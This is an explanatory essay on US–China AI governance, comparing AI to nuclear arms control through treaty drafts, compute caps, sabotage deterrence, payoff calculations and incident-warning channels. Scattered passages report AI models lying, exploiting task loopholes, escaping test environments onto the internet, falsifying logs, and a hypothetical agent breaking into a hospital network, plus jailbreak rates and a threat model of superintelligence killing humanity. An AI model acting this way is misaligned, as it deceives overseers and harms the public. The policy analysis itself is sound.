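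Scharre addressed his offer to countries in general, not China in particular. He wanted to build on export controls that the United States and its allies had already imposed, mostly to keep chips away from China. Turning his scheme into a bargain between the two powers would mean reversing part of that policy, which neither of his texts proposes. Washington would have to sell China better chips, or let Chinese scientists use the best American models, in exchange for Chinese companies accepting licences and limits.

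It is also unclear how valuable access would be. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear and existential risk at Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most states value the IAEA for its help with things like radiotherapy and power plants. He saw no comparable market failure in AI that would keep countries from getting the benefits without an agency. His doubt applies more strongly to China, which trains its own capable models.

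An American company could also cut off access overnight, because the model would run on its servers. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* depends partly on the lagging country being able to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. Using an American model does little to preserve that threat. Chips would do more because China could train its own models on them, but that is also why Washington is reluctant to sell them.

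### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want both powers to stop working towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out their draft treaty. But the draft legally defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

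Scher and colleagues point out that engineers do not write a model's goals into it, and that nobody can tell from its weights what it would do in a new situation. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. They argue that a superintelligent system with the same faults might kill everyone, either to stop people from building competitors or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable, and they note that many experts put the risk from AI at around that level.

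If they are right, Kissinger and Allison's historical rule has an exception. A government gains something from a nuclear weapon because it can decide whether to use it, but neither power gains anything from a superintelligence it cannot control.

The draft limits compute and chips together. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia processor.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
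|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring; only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Running more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in monitored facilities |
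| Research towards more capable general-purpose AI | Banned |

The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, they would take two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small cluster could break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but a banned training run on it would take too long to be worth attempting.

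These caps are low enough that some existing models exceed them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 36 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not legally train equally capable ones from scratch with the same methods. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

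Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three every year. After three years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Sudden advances make this worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would also have to find the world's AI chips and watch how their owners use them.

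An executive council would run the treaty, at first with the United States and China as its only members. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. This partly answers the sovereignty objection, since neither power could outvote the other and no world authority would own the technology, but both would still have to give up something they are spending heavily to build.

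Other countries would also have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up within six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the two powers made a pact. The members would deny chips to countries that stayed out, impose sanctions if necessary, and disrupt their projects as a last resort. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

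Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would lose its lead. They also warn that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers. They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding the limits in stages. Delay makes the cap less effective. They judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but at the rate of progress they assume, a training run at the compute cap can already do what took three times as much compute that year.

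The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers agreed to limit the development of a technology they considered very important for their security and could not replace with another. The MIRI draft would not have to be the first such case if leaders came to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves instead of an asset. Trump and Xi have both spoken of AI's risks, but neither has described it in those terms.

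### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a way to stop superintelligence that requires no agreement. Each power watches the other's AI projects and threatens to wreck any that looks like a bid to dominate through superintelligence. If both powers believe the threat, neither makes such a bid, and both slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the means as ranging from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes, which MAIM's proponents treat as a last resort.

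MAIM's attraction for governments that distrust each other is that they don't have to sign anything or admit inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would combine it with nonproliferation measures against terrorists, such as tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights from theft. But MAIM relies on the fear of attack, which Ferguson wants to calm. He thinks China may strike first if it expects an American attack, whereas under MAIM that expectation is supposed to restrain both sides.

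Deterrence is harder under MAIM than under MAD. MAD deters a government from using weapons it already has, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, the government must be deterred from finishing a research project, so its rival has to decide when the project has gone too far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this would require a clear line that each side can monitor and has communicated to the other, the ability to sabotage a project that crosses it, and the will to do so. The leading projects would also need security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing their models, but weak enough for a rival state to see their progress and break in.

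Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, doubts that either side's intelligence services would know when a rival had reached superintelligence, or when a system had begun to improve itself in earnest. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he recalls how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Weather aircraft carried paper filters that collected radioactive dust in the days and weeks after the explosion. Some senior officials still refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and thinks even its builders might take a while to recognise it.

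Governments could choose an earlier and more visible red line, but it would mark something other than the danger they want to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests drawing the line at training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill in cyberattacks. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, even researchers who supported such red lines found them hard to specify. "Autonomous self-improvement" is difficult to measure, and one participant said that a line becomes less connected to the danger as it becomes more concrete.

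Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a false alarm would lead a government to attack a rival's AI project. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat may become more dangerous over time, because if companies and governments learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only missiles will be left to threaten them with.

The MIRI draft sets its training limits well below the threshold for superintelligence, because no one can see where that threshold lies. Inspectors would count chips and operations rather than try to recognise superintelligence, much as the SALT negotiators settled for counting launchers. The draft would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. This makes violations easier to define, but it also bans much training that is probably harmless.

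### When restraint pays

A small example helps show what these proposals depend on. Two powers each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. The table gives one side's payoff, using illustrative numbers.

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

The United States and China would both be better off if both restrained their AI development than if both raced. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise of restraint alone will not keep either from racing.

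Now suppose that both have promised restraint and one cheats. With probability *p* the other side catches it and starts racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1. Otherwise the cheater races alone and gets 4. On average, cheating yields

4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Restraint yields 3, so it is better than cheating when 4 − 3*p* is less than 3, which means *p* must exceed one third. Detection does not have to be nearly certain, and *The IAEA Solution* likewise finds that a technology-sharing pact can work without perfect monitoring. But the required probability rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 10, cheating yields 10 − 9*p*, and restraint is better only when *p* exceeds seven ninths, or about 78 percent. Ferguson quotes Bessent as saying that failure to win in AI would mean "game over", and a government that believes this will want very good verification.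 The calculation also assumes that the other side catches the cheater in time. If breakout takes a few months and discovery takes a year, even a high *p* gives little protection.

The result changes if racing is dangerous for the country that does it. Suppose that a country racing alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a shared disaster, which it values at −16. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to

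0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−16) = 2

Restraint is still worth 3, so neither side gains by cheating, even if it is certain to escape detection. Scher and colleagues hope to persuade governments of roughly this view. But the result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If a government thinks the chance of disaster is 1 percent, racing alone is worth 3.8, so it again has a reason to cheat.

Even when racing alone is worth only 2, restraint depends on each side expecting the other to hold back. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, whereas racing too would get it 1. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is the better choice only when *q* is above one half. Two governments that both fear the technology could therefore still race, because each doubts that the other shares its fear.

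Talks can help with that, even if nobody can verify a cap. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get strategic rivals to negotiate. He favours a light compact with common definitions of extreme risks and minimum safeguards. Sullivan and Remler still disagree about how seriously Chinese officials took the risk of losing control over AI, and Chinese officials who hear Trump rule out any slowdown have similar reason to doubt that the US takes it seriously.

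## The case for smaller guardrails because AI differs from nuclear weapons

Many people who want urgent US–China talks on AI think nuclear treaties are the wrong model. The best known is Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the two governments negotiated the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls for sustained talks between senior officials. Either country could suffer from a terrorist's AI-designed pathogen, a market crash set off by automated trading, or a military system that starts a fight nobody ordered. He expects the two countries to go on competing hard in the meantime, and in office he worked to keep the United States ahead. He sees some merit in the nuclear analogy but thinks AI's problems call for a more inventive approach than arms control.

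### Sullivan's five differences

Sullivan names five ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons but doesn't say which kinds of agreement each one rules out. A difference that makes a treaty limiting numbers unworkable may not affect a hotline. The table roughly assesses his five differences and two more from AI Frontiers, an online magazine about AI policy.

| Difference from nuclear weapons | Hotlines and warnings | Limits on what the two powers build | Nonproliferation |
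|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are hard to verify | No effect | Defeats limits on capabilities; caps on hardware may survive | Weakens it |
| The same model has civilian and military uses | No effect | Makes them much more costly | Weakens it |
| Threats also come from terrorists and from AI itself | More useful, but harder to run | Adds a reason for them | Adds a reason for it |
| Private companies build the technology | Companies must report first | Depends on governments' power over companies | Depends on governments' power over companies |
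| Nobody knows how far capabilities will go | More useful | Fixed numbers go out of date | Fixed thresholds go out of date |
| No input is as scarce as plutonium | No effect | Weakens them | May defeat it |
| Strategic value rises gradually | No effect | Helps in one way, hurts in another | Removes the obvious dividing line |

Missiles and warheads have signatures that satellites or inspectors can detect. Sullivan thinks it is much harder to count algorithms, and harder still to work out everything an algorithm can do. That is a strong objection to a treaty that bans both sides from having models that can, for example, shut down a power grid. It is a weaker objection to a cap on chips, which are physical objects and could be counted, like the launchers under SALT I.

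Sullivan says that a "fairly straightforward line" separates peaceful nuclear power from nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA has a lot of experience policing it. The nuclear case was harder than this suggests, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors use uranium containing 3 to 5 percent of the isotope that splits easily, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. No similar measurement of a model's weights can separate peaceful from dangerous uses, since the model that tutors chemistry students may also be the one that helps a poisoner. A government that limits dangerous models therefore gives up some research and economic growth too. Dual use is less of a problem for nonproliferation as long as companies keep the weights on their own servers, because they can then refuse the poisoner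 while still helping the student.

Arms control dealt mainly with states that threatened other states. AI adds threats from terrorists and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. Sullivan sees opportunities as well as difficulties in this difference, and it does not count against any of the three kinds of agreement. Neither government wants terrorists to have a bioweapon, so both have an interest in nonproliferation. Misalignment is the MIRI researchers' main reason for wanting limits. It also exposes the weak point of a policy that consists only of guardrails, because a prompt warning that a system had escaped would be of little use if that system could kill everyone.

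Many competing private companies drive AI development in the United States, so Sullivan concludes that more people have to take part in the talks. Even with a hotline, a government may not know about an accident until a company reports it. Limits and nonproliferation depend on whether governments can make the companies comply. The companies also release their products to the public, and War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" to that in nuclear weapons.

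The fifth difference is uncertainty. Some people expect AI to be a normal technology that takes decades to spread, and others expect a superintelligence explosion within a few years. With nuclear weapons, Sullivan writes, a detonation might be slightly bigger or smaller, but "you basically knew what you were dealing with". That was true by the 1970s, when the superpowers negotiated their limits, but not at the start. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Less than nine years later, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Still, they could measure the explosion. In March 2026 discussions summarised by FAS (2026), experts also thought that the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons were comparatively well understood, while those of AI were uncertain, changeable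 and spread more widely across civilian and military life.

Uncertainty about AI causes the most trouble for agreements that set fixed numerical limits. A training cap may be needlessly strict if AI progress stalls and far too loose if algorithms improve quickly. The two governments can use a warning channel to report dangers that nobody predicted when they set it up.

### What AI Frontiers adds

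AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further than Sullivan. It criticizes figures including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have both cited the IAEA as a model for AI.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues in part that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical use is in weapons, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere and is not itself a weapon. The paper adds that AI might help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more people with physics doctorates, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons. This comparison is not very convincing, because a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, while a company can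 run thousands of copies of a model at once. The paper also dates from June 2025, before Mythos made it harder to call the danger of cyberattacks hypothetical.

The argument that AI's inputs are harder to control than nuclear ones is stronger. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members control plutonium and enriched uranium, share civilian technology with states that follow the rules, and deny it to those that want a bomb. A cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. AI's closest equivalent to these materials is the advanced chip, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. On this view, export controls slow the spread of the technology but do not stop it.

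But this evidence comes from a policy directed against China. A US–China nonproliferation agreement would make China a member of the cartel. Beijing would have a reason to stop the smuggling, and every chip factory Chinese firms built would belong to a member instead of a rival. The argument would still apply to third countries and to models that are already public.

AI Frontiers also contrasts how the two technologies confer power. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, so what matters most is whether a state has the bomb at all. In June 2025 American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites to keep Iran from getting one. AI is more like the combustion engine. Better versions are more useful, but no particular version marks a threshold. A regime like the NPT would have no obvious place to draw the line between haves and have-nots.

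For limits between two powers, gradual value has mixed effects. It means that neither side ever has enough. The missile caps left each superpower with as much as it needed, but a slightly better model may always be worth having. It also means that a rival who cheats a little gains only a little. In the restraint game from the previous section, let *x* be the payoff from racing alone and *p* the probability that the other side catches a cheat. Restraint is better than cheating when

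*p* > (*x* − 3) / (*x* − 1)

If a small lead brings only a small advantage, so that *x* is 3.3 instead of 10, the required probability falls from 78 percent to 13 percent. Modest verification could therefore support a limit on ordinary AI, although governments would also have the least reason to want one in that case. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and make AI all-or-nothing, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven, while the MIRI draft treaty starts from the opposite assumption.

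### No Hiroshima, and a less flattering nuclear history

A Foreign Affairs essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian, questions whether nuclear control worked well enough to copy. John F. Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, and admirers of nuclear control give the NPT and its inspectors much of the credit.

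The essay gives more of the credit for nuclear restraint to pressure, cost and domestic politics. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes after the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade if they complied. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand the pressure and built the bomb. China and France, two of the nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, did not join it until 1992.

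The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Iraq is a poor example. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more effort into a secret weapons programme, and international inspectors dismantled that programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

If this history is broadly right, a treaty alone would not keep dangerous AI from spreading. The United States and China would also have to pressure other countries, as the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan. They could probably do that together, but neither can pressure the other in the same way, because neither depends on the other for protection. The history is therefore more encouraging for nonproliferation than for limits on the two powers themselves.

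The essay also attributes much of the 81 years without nuclear war to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. These episodes make it hard to say how much the US–Soviet hotline contributed to the later peace, though they are not evidence that hotlines fail, since the hotline did not exist yet.

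Finally, AI has not had a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, explains that politicians therefore have to win public support for controls while some of the risks remain abstract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The incidents alarmed Washington, but they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet done widespread damage.

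The nuclear record suggests that small agreements don't need a catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima. Even after Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. The US–Soviet hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon went off. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to tell their neighbours about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. In AI, alarm over a single model, Mythos, was enough to revive interest in an emergency channel. It has not produced limits on the two powers' own models, which would require them to give up far more.

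### Nuclear control began without methods too

Supporters of arms control reply that in 1946 nobody knew how to verify a nuclear agreement either, and that Washington and Moscow trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now. Graham Allison (2024) recommends going back to nuclear history because he finds it uncomfortable to manage a technology without confident answers about its risks. Sullivan concedes much of this. Governments took years to devise export controls, tests and verification procedures for nuclear weapons, and he thinks AI is at the start of an effort that is as ambitious but more complex.

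The methods came from technical work that began before there was a treaty. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. The test ban came five years later and relied on detection of that kind. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, that the technical work should be prepared now even if a political opening seems unlikely.

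This is a good answer to two of Sullivan's five points, since research can make capabilities easier to verify and their future less uncertain. But more research won't change the fact that AI is dual-use and privately owned. The Cold War also allowed more time. Seventeen years passed between the Baruch Plan and the test ban, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

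### How an incident would become a warning

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is the smallest of the proposed guardrails. Three specialists told VOA what it would need: Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution.

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. For a warning to be due, the two governments must already have agreed what counts as an incident. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, so a warning could be due as soon as the agent got in. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital down. Washington might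 then have nothing to report until the damage was done. July's break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chengdu case is an accident, which the company and its government would both want to contain. A government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to report it, so for deliberate attacks, governments would mostly use the channel to warn about criminals and terrorists, or to ask whether the other side was responsible.

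The incident channel depends on domestic rules, because the US government cannot warn Beijing about an escape it has not heard of. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The company in this example might prefer to say nothing until its lawyers had reviewed the logs, and the logs might be wrong, as they were in July when the agents falsified them. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue more broadly in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

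The next step is to set a threshold for telling the other country, which Triolo treats as separate from reporting at home. This threshold should probably be higher than the one for reporting at home. A national agency can handle hundreds of minor reports a year and learn from them, but forwarding them all would bury the serious ones and give Beijing a catalogue of the weaknesses in American AI systems.

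Someone also has to read the report, decide whether it is credible and know whom to call. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies, but there seem to be none so far. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) reported in September that the channel amounted to an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng. Either could pass on a message, but neither has the technical expertise to explain how to shut an agent out of a hospital's network.

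The content of the message is less clear, but there is a Cold War precedent. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless. By analogy, Washington would tell Beijing that the agent was American and that nobody had ordered the intrusion. It would also explain what the company was doing to stop the intrusion and what the hospital should do in the meantime.

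To help the hospital, the message would have to include details of how the agent got in, which Chinese hackers could use to break in elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how it protects sensitive information. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could claim it was an accident. A warning is easier to believe if it arrives before the hospital has noticed anything than if it arrives after China complains. This supports Triolo's earlier trigger, even though it would produce more false alarms.

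Under Sisson's proposal, technical staff would handle most incidents. Those affecting nuclear command and control or similarly important infrastructure would go quickly to the two countries' leaders.

### Warnings modelled on disease reporting

Yang thinks a hotline between Washington and Beijing would address only part of the problem. Unlike nuclear arsenals, most AI risk is not confined to a few states, known locations and chains of command. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September, and American companies are among their users. A dangerous fault in one of these models could first appear in Lagos or São Paulo, and the American and Chinese governments might not be the first to know.

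Yang would therefore treat AI risk like a pathogen. Governments already have a system for reporting outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. Each country keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When that office hears of a worrying outbreak, it asks whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether the disease could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

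Applied to AI, rules like these would require a warning earlier than Chan's standard of serious harm would. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's servers would qualify even if it had not hurt anyone, because the event is unusual and could spread. Health officials also report outbreaks routinely, without implying that their country has done anything hostile, while reporting an AI accident to a rival's treasury secretary is bound to feel more like admitting wrongdoing.

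Countries don't always comply, though. China was slow to report SARS in 2002 and 2003, and other governments may withhold reports for fear of losing trade and tourism. The WHO partly makes up for this by monitoring the press and other unofficial sources and asking governments to confirm what it finds. An AI version would need a body with a similar role, which is a problem for Washington. Kratsios has warned against any drift towards global governance, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. The two governments could use the four questions in their own channel without creating an international body, but then no outside body would check their reports.

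### Sharing how to look for danger

Knight and Singer, whose Foreign Affairs essay appears in QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), want the two countries to cooperate before anything goes wrong. They propose that the countries share their methods for finding risks but not their findings. They point out that American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons while the two countries continued their arms race.

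American and Chinese experts could, for example, discuss how to red-team a model, which means attacking its safety controls to find out where they fail, without telling each other which attacks had worked. They could discuss how to set up the experiments, how to use other language models in place of scarce human testers, and how to test an agent that browses the web by itself. They could also discuss laboratory studies that test whether an AI model makes researchers faster or more accurate at making a compound. Researchers with different levels of expertise might try to make the compound in a secure facility, some with the model's help and some with only the published literature. The two sides could agree on how to secure the laboratory and which harmless substances to use as stand-ins, but keep to themselves the methods that experts use to get help out of the model.

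Knight and Singer draw a similar line for safeguards. Content filters and restrictions on use are outside the model, so engineers can discuss them without revealing how they built the model. They would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. Both countries need better filters, since skilled attackers can bypass current ones, which also block legitimate biodefence scientists.

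The United States would probably give more than it received. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time when testers used standard methods of getting round its safety controls, against 8 percent for comparable American models. The tester was a rival government, and the gap may have narrowed since the model's release in May 2025. China is also expanding its own testing. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. Americans use Chinese models too, so they would gain if those models became harder to misuse. But a filter outside the model works only if it is left on, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one.

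The rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because a good test for dangerous biological knowledge has to define that knowledge, and the other side can learn something from the definition alone. If the two sides share only general advice, they may learn little beyond what is already in journals. The exchange would also not inform either government of the specific dangers the other had found, so a country that discovered a serious flaw in a widely used model would still need the incident channel to report it.

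Knight and Singer offer gene editing as evidence that China will adopt shared safety norms. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, set up a national ethics committee and tightened its rules, which now match many Western ones "at least on paper". China did this without being forced to by a treaty or inspections. But it gave up very little, because gene-edited babies promised no military or economic advantage. Their other comparison is to the safety standards that Boeing and Airbus both follow, but those companies lose sales if passengers are afraid to fly.

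AI Frontiers also prefers standards to an IAEA for AI. Its models include the International Civil Aviation Organization, the US Food and Drug Administration and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Some of these are stricter than the word "standards" suggests. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer proves that it is safe, and no government restricts a frontier model that much under the agreements between Washington and Beijing. The Law of the Sea is an odd choice for these two countries because the United States has never ratified the convention and China rejected a 2016 ruling under it on the South China Sea.

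### Who should do the talking

Knight and Singer blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on mismatched delegations. Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent diplomats who cared more about foreign policy and chip controls, and the two sides talked past each other. If Knight and Singer are right, better-matched delegations could fix much of the problem, though they would help less if Remler is right that the Chinese side already understood the risks.

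Knight and Singer propose using experts who are close to government but not in it. On the Chinese side, they suggest members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Britain, whose AI Security Institute has technical expertise, could keep talking to both the US and China when relations between them are bad. Panda more specifically suggests an exchange between experts on verification.

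Diplomats call unofficial talks of this kind Track 2. An encouraging example from nuclear history is the agreement that an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, made with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986. American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. These private scientists gained access while the two governments still disagreed about whether they could verify a ban on underground tests. But they needed the Soviet government's permission, which it gave because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a test ban.

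Sullivan values unofficial talks but thinks nothing can replace direct contact between governments. Supporters of small steps disagree about how easy those steps are. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk, in which each country says what it fears and what it can do at home, is the "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Russia had opposed language similar to the Lima commitment in international bodies, so Beijing had to disagree publicly with Moscow to accept even a sentence that almost any reasonable person would accept.

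## The American case for keeping the lead instead of accepting limits

Many Americans who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose an agreement to limit it because they expect China to break one or think the United States is safer if it stays ahead. Both views have support in Washington. Before Xi's September visit, top officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify a deal, and Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Some opponents of an agreement reject arms control with China on principle, while others think a longer lead is the best way to achieve it.

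### Would a treaty bind only one side?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the first argument most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. They argue that if both countries signed a limit, American companies would obey it because American courts would enforce it. In China, the Communist Party stands above the courts and could ensure that companies ignored the limit, so the same terms would restrain only the United States. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants arms control for this reason, and also because China is behind and gains from slowing everyone else down.

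Some American advocates of keeping the lead state as a fact that "Beijing intends to cheat", but their evidence is China's record on trade agreements and other countries' past behaviour. The historical examples are weaker evidence than these advocates suggest.

The first is Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. Germany was a democracy with independent courts when it began secretly rebuilding its air force in the 1920s. In 1931 its highest court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing evidence of this. So courts don't guarantee compliance when the government wants to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to punish them, which is a different problem from failing to detect them.

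The Soviet record is more useful because it is mixed. Moscow ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and Western governments learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. It also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, but American satellites spotted it in 1983 and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. Under the INF Treaty, with inspectors on site, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union had no independent courts in any of these cases, but how much the other side could see varied.

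Dodge and Hochberg's third example is Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. That is a reason to be wary of Scharre's offer of access to AI, but it has little bearing on a cap that involves no sharing of technology. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this example.

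A better argument in the same section, close to Sullivan's, is that inspectors cannot see how people use a model. If inspectors could not check compliance with any kind of AI limit, the Soviet biological programme would be the right precedent, but caps on chips are easier to check.

The closest Chinese precedent is from 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Such attacks seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites China's poor compliance with that deal as a reason for vigilance, though it still favours talks. More recently, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government bodies, and got into roughly four. The hackers would have broken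 the 2015 promise only if they were after trade secrets for Chinese companies, because it did not cover ordinary spying. Chip smuggling broke no promise to Washington, since Beijing never agreed to American export controls.

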